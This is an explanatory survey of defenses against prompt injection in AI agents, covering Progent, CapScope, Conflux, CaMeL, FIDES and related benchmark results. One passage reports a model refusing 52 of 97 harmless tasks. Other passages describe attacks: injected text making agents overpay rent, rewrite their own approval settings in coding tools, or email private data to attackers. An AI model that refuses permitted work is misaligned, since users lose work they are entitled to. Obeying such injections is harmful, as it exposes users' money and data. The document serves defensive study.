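When the model proposes a tool call, the harness passes it to Progent before running it. Progent checks the call against the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid calls. It refuses the call if the arguments match a forbidding rule, allows it if they match an allowing rule, and refuses it if they match neither. When Progent refuses a call, the model by default receives an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so it can try something else. A rule can instead stop the agent or ask the user to decide.

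Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's rent of $1,200. The policy allows transfers only to the landlord's account and caps them at $1,500 because some months include a heating charge.

| Proposed transfer | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $1,200 to the landlord | Allow | The landlord gets the rent |
| $1,200 to a stranger | Refuse | No money moves |
| $5,000 to the landlord | Refuse | No money moves |
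| $1,500 to the landlord in a month with no heating charge | Allow | The user overpays by $300 |
| A second $1,200 to the landlord | Allow | The user pays twice |

An injected instruction could cause either of the last two transfers, and the rule would allow both. Progent's rules check only the arguments of the current call, so they can't account for whether a charge is due or how much has already been paid. Lowering the limit to $1,200 would prevent the overpayment, but it would also stop the agent from paying the heating charge when one is due. Removing the permission after the first transfer would prevent the second, but something has to change the policy at the right moment.

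Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent does not stop attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as one that steers an agent toward the attacker's product among several valid choices. It also does not address false or misleading text in the agent's answers.

### Who writes the policy

Paying rent and booking a flight need different rules, and few users would write a new policy for every request, so Progent has a language model write it. The model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions when it writes the first version, so a stranger's text cannot influence that version. An organization can also write permanent rules by hand, such as a ban on all transfers above a certain sum, and these take priority over the model's rules.

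The initial policy is often too narrow. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the policy can only let the agent find that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent now needs permission to read more mail and to post. One of those messages contains an injection that asks for a copy of the inbox. This would also require new permissions, and the request reaches the agent as text from a tool, just as Alice's did.

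To deal with this, Progent's policy model first decides after each call whether the policy might need updating, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, it reads the result and drafts a new policy. An SMT solver, a conventional program that can prove whether a set of logical conditions can ever be satisfied, then compares the old policy with the new one.

Write *A*(*P*) for the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* is a narrowing if

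*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Everything else is an expansion and needs approval. Replacing the landlord's account with a different one would be an expansion, even though the policy would still name only one account.

The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink until somebody approves an expansion, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. But this doesn't guarantee that the initial policy was right. The gate applies a policy deterministically, but a model writes that policy and can misread a vague request. If the first version lets the agent send money to any account, a transfer to the attacker needs no expansion. During an update, the policy model also reads text that the attacker may have written, so an injection can make it propose an expansion.

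In that case, the protection depends on who or what approves expansions. Progent can ask a person, follow preset rules for each tool, or automatically accept or refuse every request. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a user would see few requests. But an attacker may need only one careless approval, and Invariant had already warned that many users approve everything.

### Keeping the policy out of the agent's reach

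Checking tool calls against a policy doesn't help if the agent can edit the policy, as some coding agents could in 2025. That August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published one report a day on flaws in AI tools. Willison (2025) summarized the first fifteen in *The Summer of Johann*, including two on the coding agents Amp and GitHub Copilot.

Amp and Copilot both trusted text they read while working, and both could write files without asking the user. Those files included their own settings, which listed the actions they could take without approval. An injected instruction could make the agent relax those settings and then run commands on the developer's machine. Amp's makers have fixed the flaw, and Copilot's is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-53773. Bouras and colleagues mention a similar chain in the code editor Cursor, CVE-2025-54135, in which an injection led the agent to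 create a configuration file for MCP servers, and the attacker's code then ran on the machine.

These agents had to ask before running most commands, but they could remove that requirement by editing one file they had permission to change. Forbidding writes to that file would have prevented this, but it is safer to store the policy where none of the agent's tools can write.

Narisetty and colleagues trace this requirement to a 1972 report by J. P. Anderson on the reference monitor, a component that checks every access to a system. Anderson wanted the monitor to be impossible to bypass, impossible to tamper with, and small enough to verify. The settings flaws violated the condition against tampering. Progent's proxy mode, which protects an existing agent without changes to its code, can be bypassed because tools built into the agent may not pass through the proxy. And a policy written by a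 language model is hard to verify, even if the program that enforces it is small.

Willison notes that vendors had not fixed an alarming number of the reported flaws after 90 or 120 days, mostly where a fix would have made the tool much less useful. That excuse is weak for settings files, since an agent rarely needs to change its own approval rules.

### Progent's own results

Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on utility. GPT-4o was both the agent and the policy writer. To imitate a careless user, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. They wrote one set of rules by hand, which let the agent use harmless read-only tools in any task. They left out two attacks that permission rules are not meant to stop, both of which only steer the user toward a different legitimate hotel.

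Most of the protection came from the first policy, which cut attack success to 2.5% with updates turned off. Updates lowered it slightly further, presumably because some of them removed permissions the agent turned out not to need. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never let an agent send money without restricting who could receive it.

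These attacks were static. Shi and colleagues also ran three adaptive attacks, two written by hand and one generated by an automated search called AgentVigil. The handwritten ones tried to make the policy model add the permissions the attacker needed. Attack success rose only slightly, even when every expansion of permissions was approved. Such an attack has to fool both the policy model, which must propose the permission, and the agent, which must then use it.

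### A reproduction by LaunchSafe

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated this test on a weaker agent. They work for LaunchSafe, which sells agent security tools based on the same approach and would benefit from good results. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They ran the study three times, each time on eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments. They left out the fourth environment, Travel, because the agent kept getting stuck in long loops.

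Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a routine step that the user had already authorized, in the hope that the policy model would allow it. The averages over the three runs were:

| Environment | Attack success, no defense | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Utility, no defense | Utility with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
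| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The utility figures come from runs that included the standard attack. The defended agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task because Progent calls a model to write the policy and again after each tool call.

Progent clearly reduced attack success here, but the adaptive result is weak evidence of robustness, because an adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite wording meant to disguise the attack from the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one handwritten template, and did not use automated search or test an attack confined to actions the policy already allowed. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, chose an attack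 method for each defense and refined it over many attempts.

The choice of model is another problem. In Workspace, the small agent ignored every injection even without a defense, so those tasks can't show whether Progent stops injections. In Slack, the defended agent completed fewer than half as many user tasks as the undefended one, and an agent that completes fewer tasks for its user may also complete fewer for an attacker. The three runs gave very similar results, but they repeated the same attack on the same tasks, so they provide little evidence of how a better attack would do.

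The small policy model may also have caused part of the loss of utility. Shi and colleagues had found almost no loss when GPT-4o wrote the policies.

### A stronger test by other researchers

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more demanding test and applies it to ten defenses, including Progent. For six rounds, a language model writes an injection, analyzes how often it succeeded and why, and uses the results to write a better one. The same injection has to work across several user requests, because a real attacker seldom knows what the user will ask.

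With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, these attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defense and in 7.7% with Progent. The filter PIGuard stopped every static attack on the same model, but AutoDojo's attacks got past it in 28.0% of cases. Progent reduced the agent's utility without attacks by at most 7 percentage points across the models, whereas PIGuard reduced it by between a quarter and a half.

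This is better evidence for Progent than LaunchSafe's test, but the attacker knew only what kinds of defense exist, not which one it faced, and had only six rounds. Someone who had studied Progent and spent a week attacking it might do better.

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much each request left open. Some requests include every detail, such as a change of address that gives the new address. Others name the action but leave the details in a document, such as a request to pay the bill in a file. The vaguest ask the agent to do whatever a to-do list on a web page requires. Without a defense, static attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time for the vaguest requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two groups.

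With Progent, attack success was at most 11% in every group. On many of the vaguest tasks, Progent's policy allowed only reading, so an attacker could not get the agent to change anything. Unless that policy changes, the agent also can't carry out the user's to-do list. AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, tests how often Progent interferes with such work.

### When every action is a shell command

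Progent works best when each tool does one thing and has a few clear arguments, like a bank transfer. Many coding agents instead have a tool that takes a whole command as one argument and runs whatever the model generates. That command can delete a file, contact a server or start another program.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted Progent's rules to an agent of this kind. Their version split each command into parts and compared these with a list of permitted operations derived from the user's request. They tested it with five models, each on 200 combinations of attack and task. Attack success did not fall measurably for any model, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. The agents also became much less useful. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, utility dropped from 54.0% to 17.0%.

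There are reasons to be cautious about these very poor results for gating. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptation of Progent. They also used a language model to judge whether each attack had succeeded. It counted a run as compromised if the injection influenced the agent's actions or decisions, so it may have counted some attempts that the gate blocked. Still, the fall in utility shows how hard it is to predict which commands a coding task will need.

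### Dividing permissions between agents

A simpler way to apply rules is to split the work between two agents with different tools. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) does this with OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the unauthorized Cline release installed. One agent reads the email and writes a summary for a second agent, which can send email but sees only the summary. No model has to write a policy, because the platform doesn't give the first agent a tool for sending email.

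The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorized messages. Cheng and Tsao first tried 22,899 of them on a single agent running GPT-5 mini, and 649 succeeded. They then repeated those 649 attacks with different defenses:

| Defense | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate agents | 2 | 0.31% |
| One agent that first writes a structured summary | 92 | 14.18% |
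| Two agents with a structured summary between them | 0 | 0% |

Most of the protection came from separating the agents. The structured summary has fixed fields for the sender, subject, content and requested actions, which removes much of the persuasive wording. However, 63.7% of the summaries still contained material from the injection, so the sending agent often saw some of the attacker's content. An attacker who knew about the summary could try to write an injection that survives it. Cheng and Tsao did not test such adaptive attacks. All 649 of their attacks were static and had been written for other systems.

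The comparison with the single agent also makes the defense look slightly better than it is. The attacks succeeded against the single agent 100% of the time only because the researchers selected attacks that had already worked. Since a model's output can vary, some of them might have failed on a second try even without a defense. The paper doesn't report utility either, and the agents' main task was to summarize email, which doesn't require sending anything to outsiders.

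Bouras and colleagues applied the same idea to coding in September 2026, with finer control over permissions. Their system, CapScope, works with a team of agents. One coordinates the repair of a bug, another runs the tests, a third edits the code and a fourth checks the result. Before any agent reads the project's files, a model uses only the user's request and the file names to predict which files and commands the whole job will need. An ordinary program turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions.

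Each agent then gets only some of the permissions within that limit. The agent that runs the tests can't edit code, for instance. If a poisoned test result tells it to replace a security key in the source code, CapScope blocks the edit, although the editing agent could have made it. A single policy for the whole team couldn't block this edit, because the repair requires some agent to have permission to edit. Unlike Progent, CapScope doesn't revise the limit as the agents read more, but a user can approve an extra permission.

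CapScope also checks shell commands. It splits a combined command into its parts and requires permission for each, so permission to run the tests doesn't cover another command attached to the test command.

The researchers tested five small repairs in Python, with injections in five places, such as a code comment or the output of a test. Each injection asked for something that could have been normal maintenance but wasn't part of the repair. They ran every combination three times under four sets of permissions, all with the model Qwen3.5-Flash:

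| Permissions | Attacks that took effect | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the user's rights for every agent | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A general list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The general list had almost no effect because it covered familiar dangers, such as deleting everything, while the attacks used ordinary operations. Successful attacks fell from 33 under the shared policy to 3 under CapScope, and the agents completed just as many repairs. An attack counted as successful only if it left a particular trace on the disk, so blocked attempts did not count. The model proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, which suggests that the permissions caused the drop, not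 the model's resistance.

All three remaining attacks came through a file of project instructions that the coordinating agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues give two explanations for such failures. An agent may get broader permissions than its subtask needs, or the injected text may influence how the coordinator describes a subtask and therefore which permissions it grants. The upper limit on permissions still applies, but it includes everything the repair requires.

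CapScope took more than twice as long as an unrestricted agent, partly because agents often kept retrying an action after a refusal. Of its seven failed repairs, only two happened because the upper limit lacked a needed permission. In two others, the testing agent found the right correction but the team never passed it to the editing agent. In the last three, the team fixed the bug but ran out of time.

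The study is small, and its injections were fixed in advance, so it doesn't show how CapScope would perform against an adaptive attacker. CapScope also can't stop an allowed command, such as one that runs the project's tests, from running malicious code in the project, so the agents still need a sandbox that limits what that code can reach.

### Permission from everyone who influenced the action

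Progent and CapScope start from what the user asked for. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, start from who influenced the agent. Their system, published in November 2026, allows an action only if every person whose information contributed to it has permission to take that action. If *D* is the set of those people, Conflux allows action *a* only when

*P*(*u*, *a*) is true for every *u* in *D*,

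where *P*(*u*, *a*) means that the organization's existing access rules let person *u* take action *a*. Reading a text by another person can only reduce what the agent may do, much as in the rule that David C reported.

The Azure DevOps attack shows the appeal of this approach. The reviewer had permission to start the other project's pipeline, but the attacker who wrote the pull request didn't. Conflux would have blocked the pipeline run if it had recorded that the text came from the attacker. It wouldn't have needed to recognize the text as an injection or predict what a review requires.

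The rule also blocks useful work, such as replying to an outsider's email, because the outsider has no right to send mail from the user's account. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest ordering steps to avoid such blocks, for instance by having the agent pay the rent before it reads the day's mail. Reordering doesn't help with a reply, which depends on the email it answers. The user could solve that by granting the sender a limited right, but the running software does not yet support such grants.

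Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that Conflux prevents an agent from exceeding the permissions of anyone who influenced it, under several conditions. Every action must pass through the check, the action that runs must be the one the system checked, the permissions must be current, and the records must identify everyone who influenced the model. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Someone who controls a mail gateway could change the agent's decision by withholding a message, and the records would not show it.

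Poor records also make the system too strict. In a simulation without a language model, Conflux's rule refused 35 of 208 safe tasks when the records showed only who might have written each document. It refused none when the records reliably showed who had written each one. The simulation can't measure how often a real agent would finish its work.

The AgentDojo runs only read data, so they also don't show whether Conflux blocks harmful actions in practice or how much it reduces utility. The proof concerns permission for a type of action and doesn't guarantee that the recipient or amount is safe. If two accountants are both allowed to pay suppliers and one writes a false invoice, the agent can pay it with permission from everyone involved.

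## Keeping untrusted text away from the planner: the dual-LLM pattern, CaMeL and FIDES

Progent and CapScope check actions proposed by a model that may already have read untrusted text. Other defenses keep that text away from the model that chooses the actions. They build on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*.

### Two models and a controller

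The dual-LLM pattern splits an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can use tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools. Willison assumes that an injection may take over the quarantined model at any moment, so the privileged model must never read the quarantined model's output. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools, stores the results and gives the privileged model only the names under which it stored them, which programmers call passing values by reference.

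Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model issues an instruction to fetch the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then issues an instruction to summarize VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the resulting summary as VAR2. On the privileged model's next instruction, the controller shows VAR2 to the user. Neither the email nor the summary enters the privileged model's prompt. If the email came from the stranger in the hotel example, the quarantined model might follow the instructions in it, but it has no tool for looking up holiday dates or sending them.

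Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to sort an email into one of a few fixed categories, such as "invoice". The controller can check that the answer exactly matches one of the categories before passing it to the planner. The category may still be wrong, but it can't contain a new instruction.

Willison called the dual-LLM pattern "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake removes the protection if it lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker can still influence a summary that the user reads, for instance to persuade them to copy private data into a website.

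### A safe plan with an unsafe value

Two years later, the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* pointed out another weakness. Willison (2025) readily accepts it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

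The privileged model can plan how to send Bob the document without reading the notes. The plan is to find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. Nothing in the notes can add a step to this plan. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and an attacker who has tampered with the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model never sees the address, so it can't detect the change, and the assistant follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

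Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, describe this as the difference between control flow and data flow. Control flow is which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is how values, such as an address, reach those actions. The dual-LLM pattern protects the control flow but not the data flow.

### How CaMeL handles the request

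CaMeL, the system in the DeepMind paper, keeps the two models, but the privileged model writes its whole plan in advance as a program. The program is in a restricted version of Python, a language that current models write well. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs it step by step.

The interpreter also records each value's source, which other values went into it and who may read it. CaMeL calls this record a capability. It only describes the value, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which gave their holder the right to use a resource. A separate policy uses the record to decide whether a tool may receive the value.

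*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt and tested the system, describes one such policy, which forbids the agent to email private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. Suppose this policy applies to the request about Bob, and that Bob may read both the notes and the document. The table shows what happens to the request when the notes are unaltered and when someone has replaced Bob's address in them.

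| Step | Honest notes | Altered notes |
|---|---|---|
| The privileged model writes the program | It sees only the user's request | It writes the same program |
| The interpreter fetches the notes | It records their source and readers | It makes the same record |
| The quarantined model extracts the document's name | The right name, with the notes as its source | The right name, with the notes as its source |
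| The quarantined model extracts the address | Bob's address, with the notes as its source | The attacker's address, with the notes as its source |
| The interpreter fetches the document | The user and Bob may read it | The user and Bob may read it |
| The interpreter checks the policy | Bob is a permitted reader, so the email goes out | The attacker is not, so the interpreter stops the email or asks the user |

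The interpreter only compares the recipient with the list of permitted readers, which the attacker can't change by editing the notes, so it doesn't have to recognize the altered address as an attack.

The policy is less helpful if the attacker changes the document's name instead. It would stop the assistant from sending Bob a document he isn't allowed to read, but he could still receive the wrong document if he has access to several. The interpreter would also stop a legitimate email if Bob had requested the document because he didn't yet have access to it. The user would then have to check the address and decide whether to send the email.

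Willison describes another policy, under which the assistant sends email without asking only if the user's policy already marks the recipient's address as trusted. He also notes a privacy benefit. The privileged model never sees the results of tool calls, so a company could use a powerful online model for planning and a smaller model on the user's own machine to read private data.

### What a fixed plan costs

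Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, so each task cost roughly 2.8 times as much.

How much utility an agent loses under CaMeL depends heavily on the model. The 77%, a loss of seven percentage points, came from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it completed 30.9% of AgentDojo's tasks, half the undefended agent's 61.9%. They gave the privileged model three attempts at a working program instead of the usual ten, which explains a little of the gap. The original CaMeL paper reported about 35% for that model.

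Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates work to four others. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Stronger models evidently perform better under CaMeL's restrictions, but on these tasks even the top two models' average loss was larger than the original 7 points.

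Much of the difficulty arises because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code to process a tool's result before that result exists, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the result and then decide what to do with it. The privileged model therefore needs to know the result's exact format in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this to every tool description. They consider this a small, one-time job, which is fair for a company that controls its own tools but less so for a user who connects an agent to other people's tools.

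Some requests can't be turned into a program. If a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, the privileged model can't write the steps without reading the email. When the model can write a program, it may include conditions, such as sending one message if a meeting is on Monday and another if it isn't. Untrusted data may then influence which message is sent, but it can't cause any action that the program doesn't already include. AgentDojo contains few open-ended requests, and the later benchmark AgentDyn measures how much strict controls limit agents when there are more of them.

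### When one agent passes work to another

CaMeL's protection applies to a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when several agents work together. In their test, one agent coordinated the work, another read a database and a third sent messages, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the coordinator to send a colleague a summary of the job applicants in the database, where the researchers had planted an injection.

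The database agent and the coordinator both kept the injection away from their privileged models. But the coordinator then included the summary in a request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore read the injection and added a step to its plan. The agent sent the message that the user wanted, but also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

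The researchers call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next. They also prove that in any system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data influence a plan. The proof assumes only that agents can return what a tool gave them and use one result in the next call. For much the same reason, Willison warned in 2023 against feeding one prompt's output into another. Cheng and Tsao's pair of email agents has the same vulnerability.

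Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' repair, splits every message between agents into an instruction and a set of stored values. The receiving agent's privileged model receives the instruction but only the names of the values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains something derived from a tool's output. Each value keeps the record of its source and readers when it passes between agents.

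The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. They ran 949 attack cases for each model:

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

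Every attack that succeeded against ordinary CaMeL had crossed from one agent to another, so the repair addressed the right problem. On AssetOpsBench, it reduced completed tasks by only a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The results for the newest models are less informative. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without any help, which may only mean the attacks were too weak for it. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks even when there was no attack, perhaps because it recognized the benchmark.

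The researchers set no policies on data in these tests, so all of CaMeL's protection came from controlling what the privileged models could read. The tests therefore don't show how well its policies would prevent an altered address like the one in Bob's case.

### FIDES: a planner that may look

A planner that never sees untrusted data can't respond to it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft relax that restriction with FIDES, a system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label that lists who may read it.

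Labels have to survive when an agent combines data. If FIDES derives *z* from *x* and *y*, it treats *z* as untrusted when either of them is untrusted. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, the readers of *z* are

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

For example, if Ana, Ben and Carl may read one report and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

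FIDES also labels the planning model's context, which is the text the model has read so far. Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two rules. An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if trusted data led to it. An action that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. Designers can require a tool call to satisfy both rules or either one. If either is enough, a user can deliberately share a document with a new recipient by naming the document and typing the address, because the decision came from the user rather than from untrusted text.

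Under these rules, a single email from outside would make an ordinary agent's whole context untrusted, and the agent could then take no consequential actions. FIDES therefore stores data under a name, as in the dual-LLM pattern, but only if showing the data to the planner would make the context less trusted. For example, the planner could see when an email arrived but not its body.

FIDES plans one step at a time and can handle hidden data in two ways. It can read the data in full, which makes the context untrusted and restricts what the agent may do afterwards, or it can ask a quarantined model a question that has only a few possible answers. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three new emails and add any requested meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model is asked whether there is a request, and the planner sees only its yes or no answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined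 model extracts the date and participants into a stored value, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

An attacker could still cause a wrong answer or a false calendar entry, but a single yes or no can't contain new instructions for the planner. FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from untrusted text and reject a free-form sentence.

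| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| When it plans | Before any tool runs | One step at a time |
| What the planner sees | The user's request and descriptions of the tools | Those, data that keeps the context trusted, and any hidden data it decides to read |
| What happens if the next step depends on untrusted data | The program chooses among steps it already contains | The planner gets a restricted answer, or reads everything and loses some permissions |

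FIDES is better suited to tasks where the agent has to find out what to do next. CaMeL's plan is easier to inspect, because the complete program exists before the agent reads any data.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent. They succeeded 21 times against FIDES when it hid data but didn't enforce its rules, because the planner could still choose to read the hidden text and then act on it. With the rules in force, no attack succeeded, but that was also true of an ordinary agent with the same rules. The rules therefore provided the security, while hiding data let the agent complete more of its work:

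| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Utility, weighted by the number of tasks in each environment, was about 82% for the unprotected agent, 41% for the ordinary agent with rules and 52% for FIDES. Travel was an exception. FIDES gained nothing from hiding data there because the rules allowed many of the tools even after the agent had read untrusted text. GPT-4o also often mishandled the stored values. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

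CaMeL's 77% came from a newer and more capable model, so these figures don't show that FIDES is less useful. The results also depend on the kind of task. Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as ones where the right actions depend on data that the agent has yet to read, and 16 of those are in Banking and Slack. Many of the banking failures were by design, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES should refuse to do when the file is untrusted.

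FIDES's perfect security result depends partly on how the researchers labeled the data and counted successful attacks. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so they marked a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore covered every attack in the test. The result confirms that the rules work when the labels are right, but a company labeling its own data can't know which types of data future attacks will use. AgentDojo's own scoring also counted three successful attacks against FIDES. The researchers inspected such cases by hand and excluded those in which the rules had stopped the action or allowed it as harmless, and those in which the attacker had only changed some text.

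### Counting the user's approvals

When a rule blocks an action, an agent can ask the user to approve it. Much of Microsoft's later work on FIDES concerns how often that happens. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier comparisons made systems like CaMeL and FIDES look worse than they are. Researchers had compared how many tasks a protected agent completes without approvals with how many an unrestricted agent completes. But products such as GitHub Copilot already ask the user before most consequential actions, so a fair comparison would count those requests too.

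The researchers therefore report the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* approvals, as well as the total number of approvals across all the tasks it completes. They also built Prudentia, an improved version of FIDES whose planner knows the rules and the labels and can try to avoid breaking them. On AgentDojo, with the model o3-mini, the agents compared as follows:

| Agent | Approvals across all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
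|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent that asks only when a rule fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels make the agent more convenient to use as well as restricting it, because it can use them to determine when it doesn't need to ask for approval. Fewer requests should also reduce the careless approvals that Invariant warned about. Willison mentions that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

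Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, an agent that reads it without endorsement needs ten approvals. Once the user endorses the email, the agent treats it as trusted and can do all ten tasks without asking again. But if the user overlooks an injected instruction in the email, the agent may carry it out with no further check.

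The experiments don't measure this risk. Kolluri and colleagues counted how often the agents would have to ask for approval, and assumed that a person would stop any harmful action. They leave the design of the approval screen to future work, but suggest that it should show where the data came from and how trusted it is. That would help in Bob's case, where an email address alone gives the user little basis for a decision.

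### What the labels leave open

All of these systems can still show the user misleading text, because a false summary changes neither the plan nor the permitted readers. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that causes an empty summary. Requiring everything in an outgoing message to come from trusted data could prevent this, but the agent could then never send anyone a summary of outside mail.

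These defenses also depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although one of those people may have shared it more widely. They mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. CaMeL and FIDES also treat everything in the user's prompt as trusted, so they would mislabel text that a user pastes from a stranger's website or that arrives in a link, as in SearchLeak. Both systems treat tool descriptions as trusted too, so they don't cover tool poisoning.

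Users also have to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, as the CaMeL paper acknowledges. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires this of ordinary users. He hopes for good default policies and a clear interface.

An observer may also be able to infer some private information from which actions an agent takes or how long they take, even if the agent never sends it.

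The shortage of adaptive tests matters less for CaMeL's fixed plan than for a filter, because an email can't change a program that the interpreter is already running, however the email is worded. An adaptive attacker would more likely look for mislabeled data, a lenient policy or a user who approves everything. AgentDojo's ready-made attacks don't test any of these.

### Building narrower agents

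Three months after Google DeepMind's paper appeared, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) suggested a less ambitious goal in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models, and advise developers to build agents for particular jobs instead. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six ways to apply it:

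| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action it picks, if the attacker can influence the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | The contents of those calls, such as the text of an email |
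| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads | The stored values |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The data that the program passes along |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's request once the model has acted on it | The first step, such as which data the agent looks up |

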